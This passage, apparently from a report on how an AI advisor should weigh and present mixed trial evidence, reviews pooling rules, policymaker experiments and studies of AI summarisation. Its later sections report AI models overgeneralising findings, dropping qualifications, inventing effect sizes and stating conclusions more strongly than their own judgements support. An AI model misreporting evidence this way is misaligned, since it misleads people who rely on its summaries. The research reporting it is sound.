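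The planner then chooses the weights that minimize this number. If C is zero, every place has the same effect, and the weights depend only on precision, as in an ordinary pooled estimate. As C grows, evidence from dissimilar places could be more misleading, so more weight goes to the most similar studies. The choice of C therefore determines how pooled or context-specific the advice is.

The minimax-regret rule accepts more noise to reduce bias than a rule that minimises mean squared error does. In a simulation with 30 studies, it gave no weight to half of them, while the mean-squared-error rule used most of them. The mean-squared-error rule's largest regret was up to about 40 percent higher in the simulations. An advisor with trustworthy probabilities could instead maximise the expected gain, as in the calculation for the sixth firm. Minimax regret is most useful when nobody can defend a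 particular set of probabilities.

### Fourteen job-training trials

Ishihara and Kitagawa apply the rule to 14 randomised estimates from eight countries of how job training affects employment. They ask whether to offer training to women aged 25 or over in Japan, the United Kingdom and Peru, none of which had a trial in their data. They measure similarity by gender, age group, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), economic growth and unemployment.

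Their break-even effect is a 5-percentage-point rise in the employment rate, based on a cost of $1,500 per person and a Japanese salary of about $30,000 a year. The table shows the three methods they compare, plus a simple pooled estimate calculated from the 14 published results. Hierarchical Bayes is a form of partial pooling.

| Estimated rise in employment (percentage points) | Japan | United Kingdom | Peru |
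|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14, weighted by precision | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Minimum mean squared error | 4.6 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Minimax regret | 5.9 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

Replacing mean squared error with minimax regret raises the British estimate by 1.9 points without changing the advice, since both estimates are above 5. The Japanese estimate rises by 1.3 points, but this changes the advice from declining to adopting. All four methods lead to advice against training in Peru.

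Both the simple pooled estimate and hierarchical Bayes lead to a recommendation against training in all three countries, so the case for adopting in Japan and Britain depends on how much weight the closest studies get. For Japan, more than 60 percent of the minimax-regret weight goes to a single American estimate of 7.1 points. Its standard error is 4.6, so its 95 percent interval runs from about −2 to 16.

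The advice for Japan and Britain stays the same for any value of C from 0.02 upwards. Ishihara and Kitagawa used 0.025, which they chose by repeatedly leaving out one study and deciding from the rest. At that value, the rule correctly predicted the sign of the omitted estimate in 11 of 14 cases. But they acknowledge that this method has no theoretical justification, and 0.025 is not far above 0.02. If C were zero, the rule would use the precision-weighted average and advise both countries to decline. They also assume no publication bias. A cautious official in Tokyo might reasonably want a pilot before paying for a national programme.

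### The case for and against a pooled default

A default is the advice a client gets unless there is a reason to depart from it. A pooled default is simple, and an auditor can check it by recalculating one average. To check the advice for Japan, an auditor would also have to assess the choice of features, the distance measure and the value of C.

All-or-nothing rules also have the attraction of equal treatment. Ishihara and Kitagawa consider only such rules, partly because everyone in the target population then gets the same treatment. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that norms of "equal treatment of equals" can rule out splitting a population, and shows how to calculate the resulting loss. In the coaching example, treating all managers alike raises the largest regret from 0.8 points to 1 point. However, the norm applies only to equals, so it does not require an advisor to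 ignore a difference that changes the effect.

A pooled default also makes it harder for people to get the advice they already want. A manager who dislikes coaching can point to the firm's high turnover, while a company that sells coaching can point to the firm's young workforce. With 15 features to choose from, either can usually find one that seems to matter. An advisor that accepts such reasons will give similar firms different advice depending on who wrote the question.

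An exception can lose more if it is mistaken than it gains if it is correct. Suppose the advisor tells the 40 percent of clients with high turnover to decline coaching. If turnover explains the poor results, this gains 0.6 points per client, averaged over all clients. If turnover is irrelevant, it loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points per client, more than even perfect tailoring could gain.

The main argument against a pooled default is that it causes avoidable harm when the effect is positive in some settings and negative in others. Of every 1,000 clients like the sixth firm, about 250 would follow the advice to adopt and end up below break-even. Larger gains elsewhere would not compensate them. But the harm is avoidable only if the advisor can identify those clients in advance, and it cannot do so with much confidence from the five coaching trials.

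If an advisor gave a government ministry the average of the NGO and government results from the Kenyan teacher trial, it would ignore strong evidence about that ministry's own situation. Pooling by default is therefore easiest to defend when nobody has good evidence that some factor changes the effect, and hardest when a trial has tested such a factor directly.

### One advisor with thousands of clients

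An AI advisor that misjudges coaching can repeat the mistake with thousands of firms, whereas a consultant may mislead only a few. Differences between firms largely average out over 1,000 clients, but an error in the estimated average carries over to all of them. If the advisor recommends coaching to all 1,000, there is about a 7 percent chance that the true average is below break-even and the clients lose overall. Publication bias in the trials would skew the estimates for every client in the same direction.

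Asking a second AI model may provide little protection against the first one's errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions whose answers had become known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Some answers may have been in the training data, which complicates the result, and one of the models, GPT-4o, is now outdated.

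*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline an analyst chooses. Some questions are hard for everyone, and independent human experts would also make similar mistakes if they had all read the same five trials.

Shared advice can do harm even when it is more accurate than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

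If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the candidate ranked second, and any error in the ranking affects both firms. If the second firm has its own independent ranking, the remaining candidates are judged afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if they both used human evaluators.

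*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* by Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) examines how bad this can get. They prove that when each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half the best achievable. This holds for any number of firms, provided each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. They call the result reassuring, although losing half the value would still be serious. If the sources are badly biased, the loss has no such limit.

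These hiring results do not carry over directly to coaching, because only one firm can hire a given candidate, while many firms can run coaching programmes at once. If adopting coaching is right for every client, the best policy is to recommend it to all of them, and varying the advice for the sake of diversity would only cause losses. The hiring model is more relevant if good coaches are scarce or if firms gain mainly by taking customers from one another.

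Uniform advice can still limit what an advisor learns. If every client coaches all its managers at once, there is no comparison group, and the advisor may never find out which firms lose. Learning what separates those firms from the ones that gain could be worth up to 0.7 points per client, while learning the exact average effect would be worth only about 0.06 points, because the average is probably already above break-even.

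The advisor can learn this without giving any client worse advice. It could recommend coaching to all 1,000 clients and invite 100 of them to delay it for a randomly chosen fifth of their managers. Each participating firm would give up an expected 0.6 points in the first year, or 0.06 points per client averaged over all 1,000. A single firm might not find the trial worthwhile for itself, but the results could improve the advice to every later client. Before firms agree to take part, the advisor should tell them that they would bear the expected loss while others would share the benefit.

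## How do decision-makers use averages and local evidence, and how should an advisor present them?

Good advice about coaching helps the sixth firm only if its managers understand it well enough to act on it. The most relevant experiments on how people use such evidence involve government officials, not company managers. In most of them, officials choose between hypothetical programmes, so that researchers can vary one feature of the evidence at a time.

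### What officials give up for local evidence

In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked 156 policy professionals to choose between pairs of programmes for raising school enrolment. The participants were attending workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About half were government officials, and most of the others worked for the two banks. Each programme came with a study result, and the descriptions varied in the estimated effect (0, 5 or 10 percentage points), the width of its confidence interval, the study's method and location, and whether a local expert recommended the programme.

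Judging by their choices, government officials would accept an estimated effect 5.0 points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 5.8 points smaller if the study came from their own country rather than another region of the world. Vivalt and colleagues note that the median effect of 36 conditional cash transfer programmes on enrolment was 5.1 points. At face value, then, officials would give up about as much estimated effect for either kind of local support as a typical programme of this type achieves.

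Both figures are imprecise, with standard errors of 2.8 and 3.0 (Vivalt 2025, *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline*), so the 95 percent intervals run from slightly below zero to about 11 points. For officials and bank staff combined, a study from the same country was worth 6.7 points and an expert's recommendation 3.1, both with smaller standard errors. The preference for local studies is therefore better established than the preference for local experts.

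Some preference for local studies makes sense when effects vary between settings. Partial pooling would move a result from elsewhere towards the average, lowering a very good result and raising a very bad one, whereas a flat discount of 5.8 points lowers both. The main analysis assumes the same discount for every size of effect, so it cannot show which approach the officials took.

Participants valued the expert's recommendation even though they learned nothing about the expert's reasons. An AI advisor that introduces the pooled estimate as "advice for a firm like yours" might gain similar trust without any local evidence. The experiment did not involve AI, but this possibility is a good reason for an advisor to say where its estimate comes from.

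### Why location mattered less to American officials

In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) ran a similar experiment with 1,713 local government staff in the United States and got a very different result. Each participant saw four tables, each of which compared on 15 features two hypothetical programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. Participants said which programme, if either, they would recommend.

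| Change in the description | Rise in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable political conditions | 8.9 |
| Lower instead of higher cost | 5.7 |
| Programme can use existing processes | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
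| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 (not significant) |

The study's location made little difference. A large effect mattered more than three times as much as location or any other feature. In the enrolment experiment, by contrast, a study from the official's own country was worth 5.8 points, more than half the 10-point difference between the smallest and largest effects.

The setting of the American experiment probably explains part of this gap. Participants had to imagine working for a fictional city called Cityville, about which they knew very little. They could therefore learn less from a study done "in your city" than the officials at the workshops could learn from a study done in their own country.

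The American tables also stated whether the council supported a programme and whether the city would need to hire staff. People who know these facts have less reason to care where the study took place. In the enrolment experiment, participants may have used location to guess at all such facts. The larger number of features is a less likely explanation, because in pilots Spohn and colleagues found no systematic difference between tables with fewer than 10 features and those with more than 20.

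Americans sometimes take the setting into account. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, asked US state and local education leaders to choose between studies of charter schools. They preferred studies with more sites and studies of places similar to their own district. Nakajima told them how much the pupils in each place differed from those in their own district in poverty and race, but not what the studies had found. People may give similarity more weight when no large effect draws their attention.

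The samples also differ. Spohn and colleagues emailed 227,721 people, and only 0.7 percent responded. Because the researchers randomised the descriptions, comparisons among those who answered are sound, but those who did not respond might have chosen differently. The workshops had a response rate of 82 percent, but everyone there was already interested in evaluation.

Spohn and colleagues also found a halo effect. With everything else held constant, participants rated a study with a large effect 0.33 standard deviations higher on internal validity than one with no effect, and 0.17 standard deviations higher on external validity. A manager might assume that firm A ran a better or more relevant trial than firm D, even though the two trials were equally precise. An advisor can counter this by describing the quality of the trials before giving their results, although Spohn and colleagues did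 not test that order.

Participants' recommendations also depended on the unit used to report the effect. In the eviction scenario, 6 percent of tenants faced eviction and the standard deviation between cities was 3 percentage points, so a fall of half a standard deviation was the same as a fall of 1.5 percentage points or 25 percent. Participants were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave it as a percentage change than when it used either of the other units. An advisor can avoid exploiting this by giving the effect in the same unit as the client's break-even effect, so that the client can compare the two directly.

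### Good news and neglected uncertainty

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how people change their minds when they see new results. They recruited 400 officials, staff of aid organisations and researchers. Each participant first spread probabilities over the possible effects of a programme on enrolment. They then saw two hypothetical results, which were either better or worse than they had expected, and gave new probabilities. The change in a participant's average expectation gives the weight k on the new evidence:

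new belief = old belief + k × (new result − old belief)

Someone with a k of 0 ignores the new result, and someone with a k of 1 adopts it completely. In the analysis that kept values between −0.5 and 1.5, k was about 0.17 higher for good news than for bad news. Only 55 percent of answers fell between 0 and 1, and among those the gap was about 0.08 and not statistically significant. People seem to respond more to good news, but the size of the difference depends on whether answers outside the 0 to 1 range are included.

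Participants also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, although the evidence for this varied between tests. Vivalt and Coville simulated how both biases would affect a typical participant who saw six studies of cash transfers. The participant would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 points, while someone who weighed the evidence correctly would expect 4.1. The participant's 95 percent interval would be 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2. Researchers and officials did not differ significantly in either bias.

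People did take some account of uncertainty. In another part of the experiment, participants divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. The share they gave to cash transfers was 8.4 percentage points lower when the results had wide intervals.

These intervals covered only the uncertainty within each study. Vivalt and Coville presented the results as replications and did not test whether people also neglect differences between settings, so it is unclear how well managers would understand a prediction interval, which includes those differences.

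A single discouraging result can also influence people too much. The Becker Friedman Institute summarises an experiment with officials who run college savings accounts and similar schemes. Those who learned the results of one trial became more doubtful about similar programmes in other contexts, and even about the scientific approach in general. A manager who hears about firm D first might dismiss coaching in the same way.

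### Aids to judgement

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked American federal employees for the most they would pay for hypothetical programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they changed a final outcome or only a step towards it. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, 191 employees took part, and doubling a programme's impact raised the amount they would pay by only about a third.

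This is consistent with the strong response to large effects in the other American experiment, because seeing that a large effect is better than none is easier than judging how much more a programme is worth when it reaches ten times as many people.

Toma and Bell tested two aids. One showed two similar programmes side by side, which raised responsiveness to impact from 0.33 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that the value people give a programme rises in proportion to its impact. The other converted the total cost into an annual cost per person affected, which raised responsiveness to 0.53 without adding new information. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* explains that both aids worked by lowering the value people gave to programmes with little impact. The benefit did not carry over to later decisions made without an aid, so an advisor would need to provide one every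 time.

For the sixth firm, the equivalent is to compare the expected gain of 4 percent with the 1 percent it needs and with whatever else it could buy with the money. Neither aid deals with conflicting studies.

Other experiments tested how to describe the evidence. In a practice question about temperature, Vivalt and Coville's participants gave new information more weight when they saw the interquartile range (the middle half of the values) as well as a confidence interval. In Nakajima's study, education leaders changed their beliefs more when they also read a short, plain explanation of how researchers had produced the evidence, and the change lasted at least six weeks.

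Sample sizes may be easier to understand than confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville asked online workers how many tokens they would pay for study results of different precision:

| | Most precise result | Least precise result |
|---|---|---|
| What the information was worth | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| Offer when described by its 95% interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Offer when described by its sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

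Sample sizes brought the offers only slightly closer to the true values. Brazilian officials also changed their beliefs more readily when a study had a large sample, according to the Chazen Institute's *The Power of Knowledge*. But sample size doesn't measure how much effects differ between firms, so the client still needs a range.

### What organisations do with the results

Outside experiments, clear local evidence often fails to change what governments do. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 nudge trials. The cities had the kind of local evidence that officials in the enrolment experiment valued highly, yet they adopted the nudge in only 27 percent of cases. The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict adoption. The best predictor was whether the city had tested the nudge in a communication it was already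 sending out.

Rao's *Program Evaluations and Policy Spending* (2024) compared the results of 128 evaluations of cash transfers in Latin America and the Caribbean with what governments later spent on the programmes. It found no relationship, except when results arrived quickly. Governments probably knew the results, since they had collaborated on more than half of the evaluations (VoxDev, *The evidence gap on evidence use*, 2026).

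Cutting or expanding cash transfers is politically difficult, and a firm may find it easier to change course. Still, an advisor should probably ask whether coaching could fit into the firm's existing training, since the firm may never carry out a sound recommendation that requires a new process.

### Presenting the coaching evidence

The shortest format is the average alone: "Coaching raises output by 4 percent on average." This would lead the sixth firm to the right decision, but its managers would not learn about the one-in-four chance of falling short of break-even.

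In *Learning about Cumulative Learning*, Nellis, Dunning and colleagues asked 55 people, mostly policy practitioners in Washington, to predict the result of one study of whether information about politicians changes how people vote. The participants first heard presentations on other studies. A pooled result from five studies improved their predictions compared with a presentation that contained no results. A separate Brazilian study with a large effect made their predictions about vote choice worse.

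The pooled result did not lead to significantly better predictions than a single study from the same project. This was a favourable test for averages, because all the studies in the project had found little or no effect, so averaging them did not obscure any disagreement.

A one-word label gives even less information than an average. Spohn, Linos and colleagues (2026), in *What makes research adoptable at scale?*, propose calling a programme "effective" if at least two credible studies have tested it and more than half of them found the desired effect. If the desired effect is a statistically significant gain, coaching would be "effective", because three of the five firms had one. They suggest also trying a stricter threshold of 75 percent, under which coaching would be "mixed". The sixth firm could not tell from either label how much it might gain or lose.

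An advisor could instead give only the range, such as "The effect at your firm could be anywhere from −10 to 18 percent." This shows the uncertainty, but it doesn't tell managers that effects near 4 percent are much more likely than effects at either end. Managers may then focus on the possible loss if they are cautious, or on the possible gain if they are enthusiastic.

Listing the five results has a similar weakness, because a manager who wants coaching can cite firm A and one who does not can cite firm D. As Vivalt says of development research, "you can often find a study to support your views". If people respond more to good news, the manager citing firm A may be more persuasive.

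A better format combines an estimate for the client, the range around it, and the fact most likely to change the advice. For the sixth firm, the estimate is still the average of 4 percent, which the advisor compares with the firm's break-even effect. The advisor can give the middle half of the prediction, about 0.5 to 7.5 percent, rather than only the very wide 95 percent range.

Brien (2026), in *What to Do When the Evidence Wasn't Made for Your Country*, similarly suggests that government ministers look at the full range of effects and work out where their own country is likely to fall within it. Brien advises them to ask whether the effect depends on local conditions that vary widely, whether their country has its own evidence, and whether anyone has estimated how biased that evidence is. If the country has no evidence of its own, Brien recommends starting from the international average.

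The advisor should ask only about facts that could change the recommendation. On current evidence, a rule that stops managers from changing how their teams work would change it, but high staff turnover would not.

### A model answer

Suppose the sixth firm has told the advisor that coaching is worthwhile if it raises output by more than 1 percent. The advisor could reply:

> I recommend adopting the coaching if your line managers are free to change how their teams work. If they are not, I would advise against it until they are. The trials did not test this, but managers can only benefit from coaching if they can act on it. Five firms have tested the coaching in randomised trials of similar precision. Three saw clear gains, one result was inconclusive, and one firm seems to have lost output. My best estimate for your firm is a gain of about 4 percent, and you need 1 percent for the coaching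 to pay for itself. There is roughly an even chance that the true effect is between 0.5 and 7.5 percent, but it could be well outside that range, and there is about a one in four chance that the coaching would not pay for itself. The estimate is the average for the five firms. I have not adjusted it for your size, industry or staff turnover because the trials do not show that these matter. If you go ahead and expect to continue for at least three years, I suggest coaching a randomly chosen four-fifths of your managers first, so that after a year you can compare their teams' output with that of the teams whose managers are still waiting.

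The answer mentions the firm that seems to have lost output but does not name or describe it, because those details would lead the client to look for a resemblance. A client who wants to check the advice should still be able to ask for all five results.

Decision-makers have tried out several parts of this answer in experiments, but not the whole:

| Format | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|
| Pooled result | Tested by Nellis and colleagues, with studies that agreed |
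| Confidence interval | Tested by Vivalt and Coville, but not as a range for a new setting |
| Interquartile range added | Tested by Vivalt and Coville, on a question about temperature |
| Sample size instead of an interval | Tested by Vivalt and Coville, on online workers only |
| Options side by side, or cost per person | Tested by Toma and Bell |
| One-word label based on a majority of studies | Proposed by Spohn and colleagues |
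| Client's place within the range of effects | Proposed by Brien |
| Client's estimate, its range and the deciding fact | Proposed here |

Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving managers the five coaching results in randomly chosen formats and varying the break-even effect. They could then check how many managers chose the better option and how many could state the chance of a loss.

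## Do AI models keep the limits of studies when they summarise them?

The model answer for the sixth firm depends on an accurate summary of the trials. It mentions that one firm seems to have lost output and that the trials do not show whether staff turnover matters. An advisor that omits such limits will give worse advice, even if it handles the statistics well. Researchers have tested for these omissions mostly in summaries of medical and scientific papers, so the results apply only loosely to evidence about organisations.

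### Broader claims than the studies made

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts. These were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. Two coders marked a text as "generalised" if it did any of the following when stating its results:

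- made a claim about a whole category, without saying how many or which members it covered, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people studied
- recommended an action.

According to one abstract, for example, two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo. A similar summary in the coaching example would turn "coached managers' teams at firm A produced 8 percent more" into "coaching raises output by 8 percent", and a client could not tell that the figure came from a single firm.

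Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o received a simple request to summarise them, 65 of its summaries contained one, a net increase of 45. The table shows the net increase for this prompt and two others. The second prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Net increase in generalised conclusions, per 100 medical abstracts | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
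|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The study's best-known figure, that some models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, covers the first three rows. Asking for accuracy increased overgeneralisation in every model that received this prompt except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across all models. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this.

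They also compared three of the models with experts who summarise medical articles for the newsletter NEJM Journal Watch. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain a generalised conclusion, but this figure is a ratio of odds. For example, if 40 percent of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 76 percent of the models' summaries would have, which is less than twice as many. The experts were also writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have exaggerated more than they did.

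The coding measures how far a summary departs from the original, not whether its claims are false. Changing "did not" to "does not", for example, is often harmless. Turning a finding into a recommendation matters most for an advisor, but this was rare in the models for which Peters and Chin-Yee report it. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo did this in 5 of 200 summaries.

### Newer models and mixed evidence

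Newer models have replaced all ten in the study, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on them. The closest follow-up, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), examines how AI-written reports can make mixed evidence sound settled, a problem closer to the coaching example.

Singha Roy and colleagues call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. To detect this, they use one AI agent to search a report's cited documents for support and another to search them for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. An AI judge then scores the conclusion from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more means it is materially misleading.

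The share of conclusions that scored 3 or more ranged from about 23 to 93 percent across seven systems and four sets of questions. On the largest set, it was just under 30 percent for OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6, just over half for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. A person who scored a sample on the same scale gave a 3 or more to only 62 percent of the conclusions that the judge had scored that highly.

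Smoothing was more pronounced when the system had to make a choice, such as which of two approaches looked more promising. It tended to drop important qualifications to justify its choice. "Should we adopt coaching?" also requires a choice, so an advisor may be most likely to overstate the evidence when a client wants a decision.

The systems also opened few of the pages they cited (19 percent for Luna and 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 5) and otherwise relied on search results. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had the two models write new reports with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or with both.

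| Share of conclusions scoring 3 or more | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions worked best when the model also had the text it needed to follow them. The instructions did not backfire as the 2025 accuracy prompt had, but the models, task and wording all differed, so the reason is unclear.

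Other tests of prompts give mixed results. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt about whether the evidence was sufficient on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The prompt cut the share of medical answers with unsafe overconfidence from 49 to 25 percent, although the size of the drop depended on which AI model graded the answers. *ConflictScore* (2026), which checks each claim in an answer against each source document, found that prompting models for balance helped only to a limited extent. It also found that models given all the documents at once tend to merge or overlook contradictory details. An advisor might therefore do better to read the five coaching trials one at a time before combining them.

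### Tests against systematic reviews

A stricter test is whether a model reaches the same conclusion as experts who have reviewed the same studies. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, turned the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions. Each question asked whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. They gave 24 models the studies behind each finding but not the review itself.

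The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62 percent of the time. Models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to give a more definite answer that looked plausible. Prompting them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not solve the problem.

DeepSeek V3's accuracy was 92 percent when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41 percent when none did. Conflicting evidence seems to make models less accurate, but there are other possible explanations for the gap. Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed with the review, so some apparent disagreement may exist only because the model misread the studies. Several small studies can also be inconclusive individually but clear when combined, in which case the model's mistake would be failing to pool them.

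These models are also outdated, and newer tests ask AI agents to find the studies themselves. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026) used 268 Cochrane reviews published after the models' training data ended. They blocked access to the reviews because agents otherwise tended to find the answer and copy it. They broke each agent's conclusion into single facts and compared them with the review. The F1 score is high only if the agent's facts are correct and cover most of what the reviewers concluded.

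The best of the original eight systems scored 0.337 out of 1, and a newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, scored 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95. Jung and colleagues read 20 of the agents' logs and found that in 18 the agent had made errors when combining the evidence, such as overstating evidence that the reviewers had called "very uncertain" or inventing effect sizes. Finding the wrong sources was less common.

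The scores probably make the agents look worse than they are, because a true statement counts against an agent if the review does not mention it. Two doctors judging whether a review supported a statement also agreed only 69 percent of the time. But consumer products made mistakes too, even when they were free to find the review. Google AI Overview contradicted the review on at least one fact in 56 percent of its conclusions, and OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, did so in 51 percent.

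Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, studied how agents express certainty. Cochrane reviewers rate certainty from high to very low on the GRADE scale, and each level has matching language. A treatment "probably" works if certainty is moderate and "may" work if it is low. Gumus gave four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, 65 questions from recent reviews and let them search for the answers.

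| Error when the agents could find the review | Share of answers, by model |
|---|---|
| Wrong direction of effect | 3–7% |
| Certainty wrong by more than one level | 2–4% |
| Wording that does not match the certainty | 19–33% |

Most answers with mismatched wording stated an acceptable level of certainty but then described the effect in language that did not fit it. The mismatched wording was too strong 78 percent of the time. Mismatches were most common for low-certainty evidence, occurring in 48 percent of answers, compared with 10 percent for high-certainty evidence. A coaching advisor could make the same mistake by telling the client that the evidence is uncertain and then writing "coaching raises output by 4 percent".

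Nearly half of the overly strong statements were plain claims that a treatment made little or no difference, and doctors have yet to judge whether these should count as errors. Models can also understate certainty. When Gumus hid the reviews, 10 of the 17 poor answers examined gave a lower level of certainty than the reviewers had, because the agents could not see all the evidence behind the reviewers' rating. No leading commercial model was tested.

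### When a correct judgement does not reach the answer

Models are often better at judging evidence than these errors suggest. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the strength of evidence in papers on cancer-causing microbes similarly to experts, though GPT-5 was slightly stricter.

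Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, measured the gap between what models judge and what they report, using 40 research questions that nobody had yet answered. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98 percent of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8 percent of its ordinary answers. Instead, it described related papers as if they had partly settled the question. All six leading systems had gaps of at least 30 percentage points. Among 22 models given identical papers, the more capable ones had more accurate judgements but larger gaps.

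This is a serious risk for the sixth firm, because much of the advice it needs is about what nobody has studied. An advisor might correctly judge that no trial has tested whether turnover matters but still write that the evidence "points to" turnover. Zyskind reduced this kind of error by having each model judge the question and check the cited papers in separate steps, then building a fixed answer from the results. The share of GPT-6-Astra's answers that clearly said a question was unstudied rose from 8 to 95 percent.

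Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a more general account of how outside evidence changes a model's answer. Suppose a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, but a calculator wrongly reports 137. Before the report arrives, the model already gives some probability to each possible answer. The report then changes the odds of 137 against 127 roughly as follows:

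new odds = (old odds)<sup>w</sup> × strength of the report

Here w is the weight on the model's initial odds. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, w would be 1. In arithmetic tests on nine models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their own initial odds.

As an invented example, suppose w is 0.4 and the report multiplies the odds by 5. If the model initially rated 137 a quarter as likely as 127, the new odds are 2.9 to 1 in favour of 137, and the model adopts the error. If it initially rated 137 a hundredth as likely, the new odds are about 0.8 to 1, and it narrowly keeps the right answer. The same report is therefore more likely to change the model's answer when the model already gave the reported answer a higher probability. An outside source that repeats a model's typical mistakes does more harm than one that makes random mistakes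 equally often.

Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models in more than ten million trials and also found that models often use wrong answers that they correctly reject when asked to check them. In logic tasks, models that rejected an invalid answer when checking it still used it 93 to 100 percent of the time when an outside source supplied it. In some scientific tasks, the rate reached 99.4 percent.

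These results are only indirectly relevant to mixed evidence. Each arithmetic problem had one correct answer. Some logic problems had several, but every answer could be checked. No calculation can show whether coaching will work at the sixth firm. If the pattern also holds for mixed evidence, an advisor that already favours coaching might give firm A's result more weight than firm D's. It might also accept a client's argument about turnover that it would reject if asked about it alone. This makes Zyskind's approach attractive, because the fixed answer forces the advisor to use the result of its own check.

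### Two evidence tools in use

Some organisations have built tools that give a model selected evidence and a set procedure for handling it. The World Bank's ImpactAI answers questions about development programmes using a database of randomised trials. Policy Atlas, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, searches more than 400 million academic works and 20 million policy documents. About 100 people in UK government departments had tried Policy Atlas by September 2026, according to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*.

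| | ImpactAI | Policy Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a study's setting | Geographic coverage and target population | Not among the listed fields; a comparison of transferability is planned |
| Evidence score | None described, but the database contains only randomised trials | One to five stars, mainly by type of evidence |
| Handling of several results | Groups results by version of the programme and calculates an average | Lists every document with its category and scores groups of similar programmes |
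| Reported evaluation | Names three areas to test, without results | 76.7% accuracy in classifying 90 documents |

*ImpactAI* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool that identifies the programme, outcome and region a question concerns, then finds matching trials. It converts their effects to a common scale, calculates a random-effects average and has a language model write an answer using only those trials. Each claim in the answer links to a record showing the study's country, design and population, so a user can check whether the setting resembles their own.

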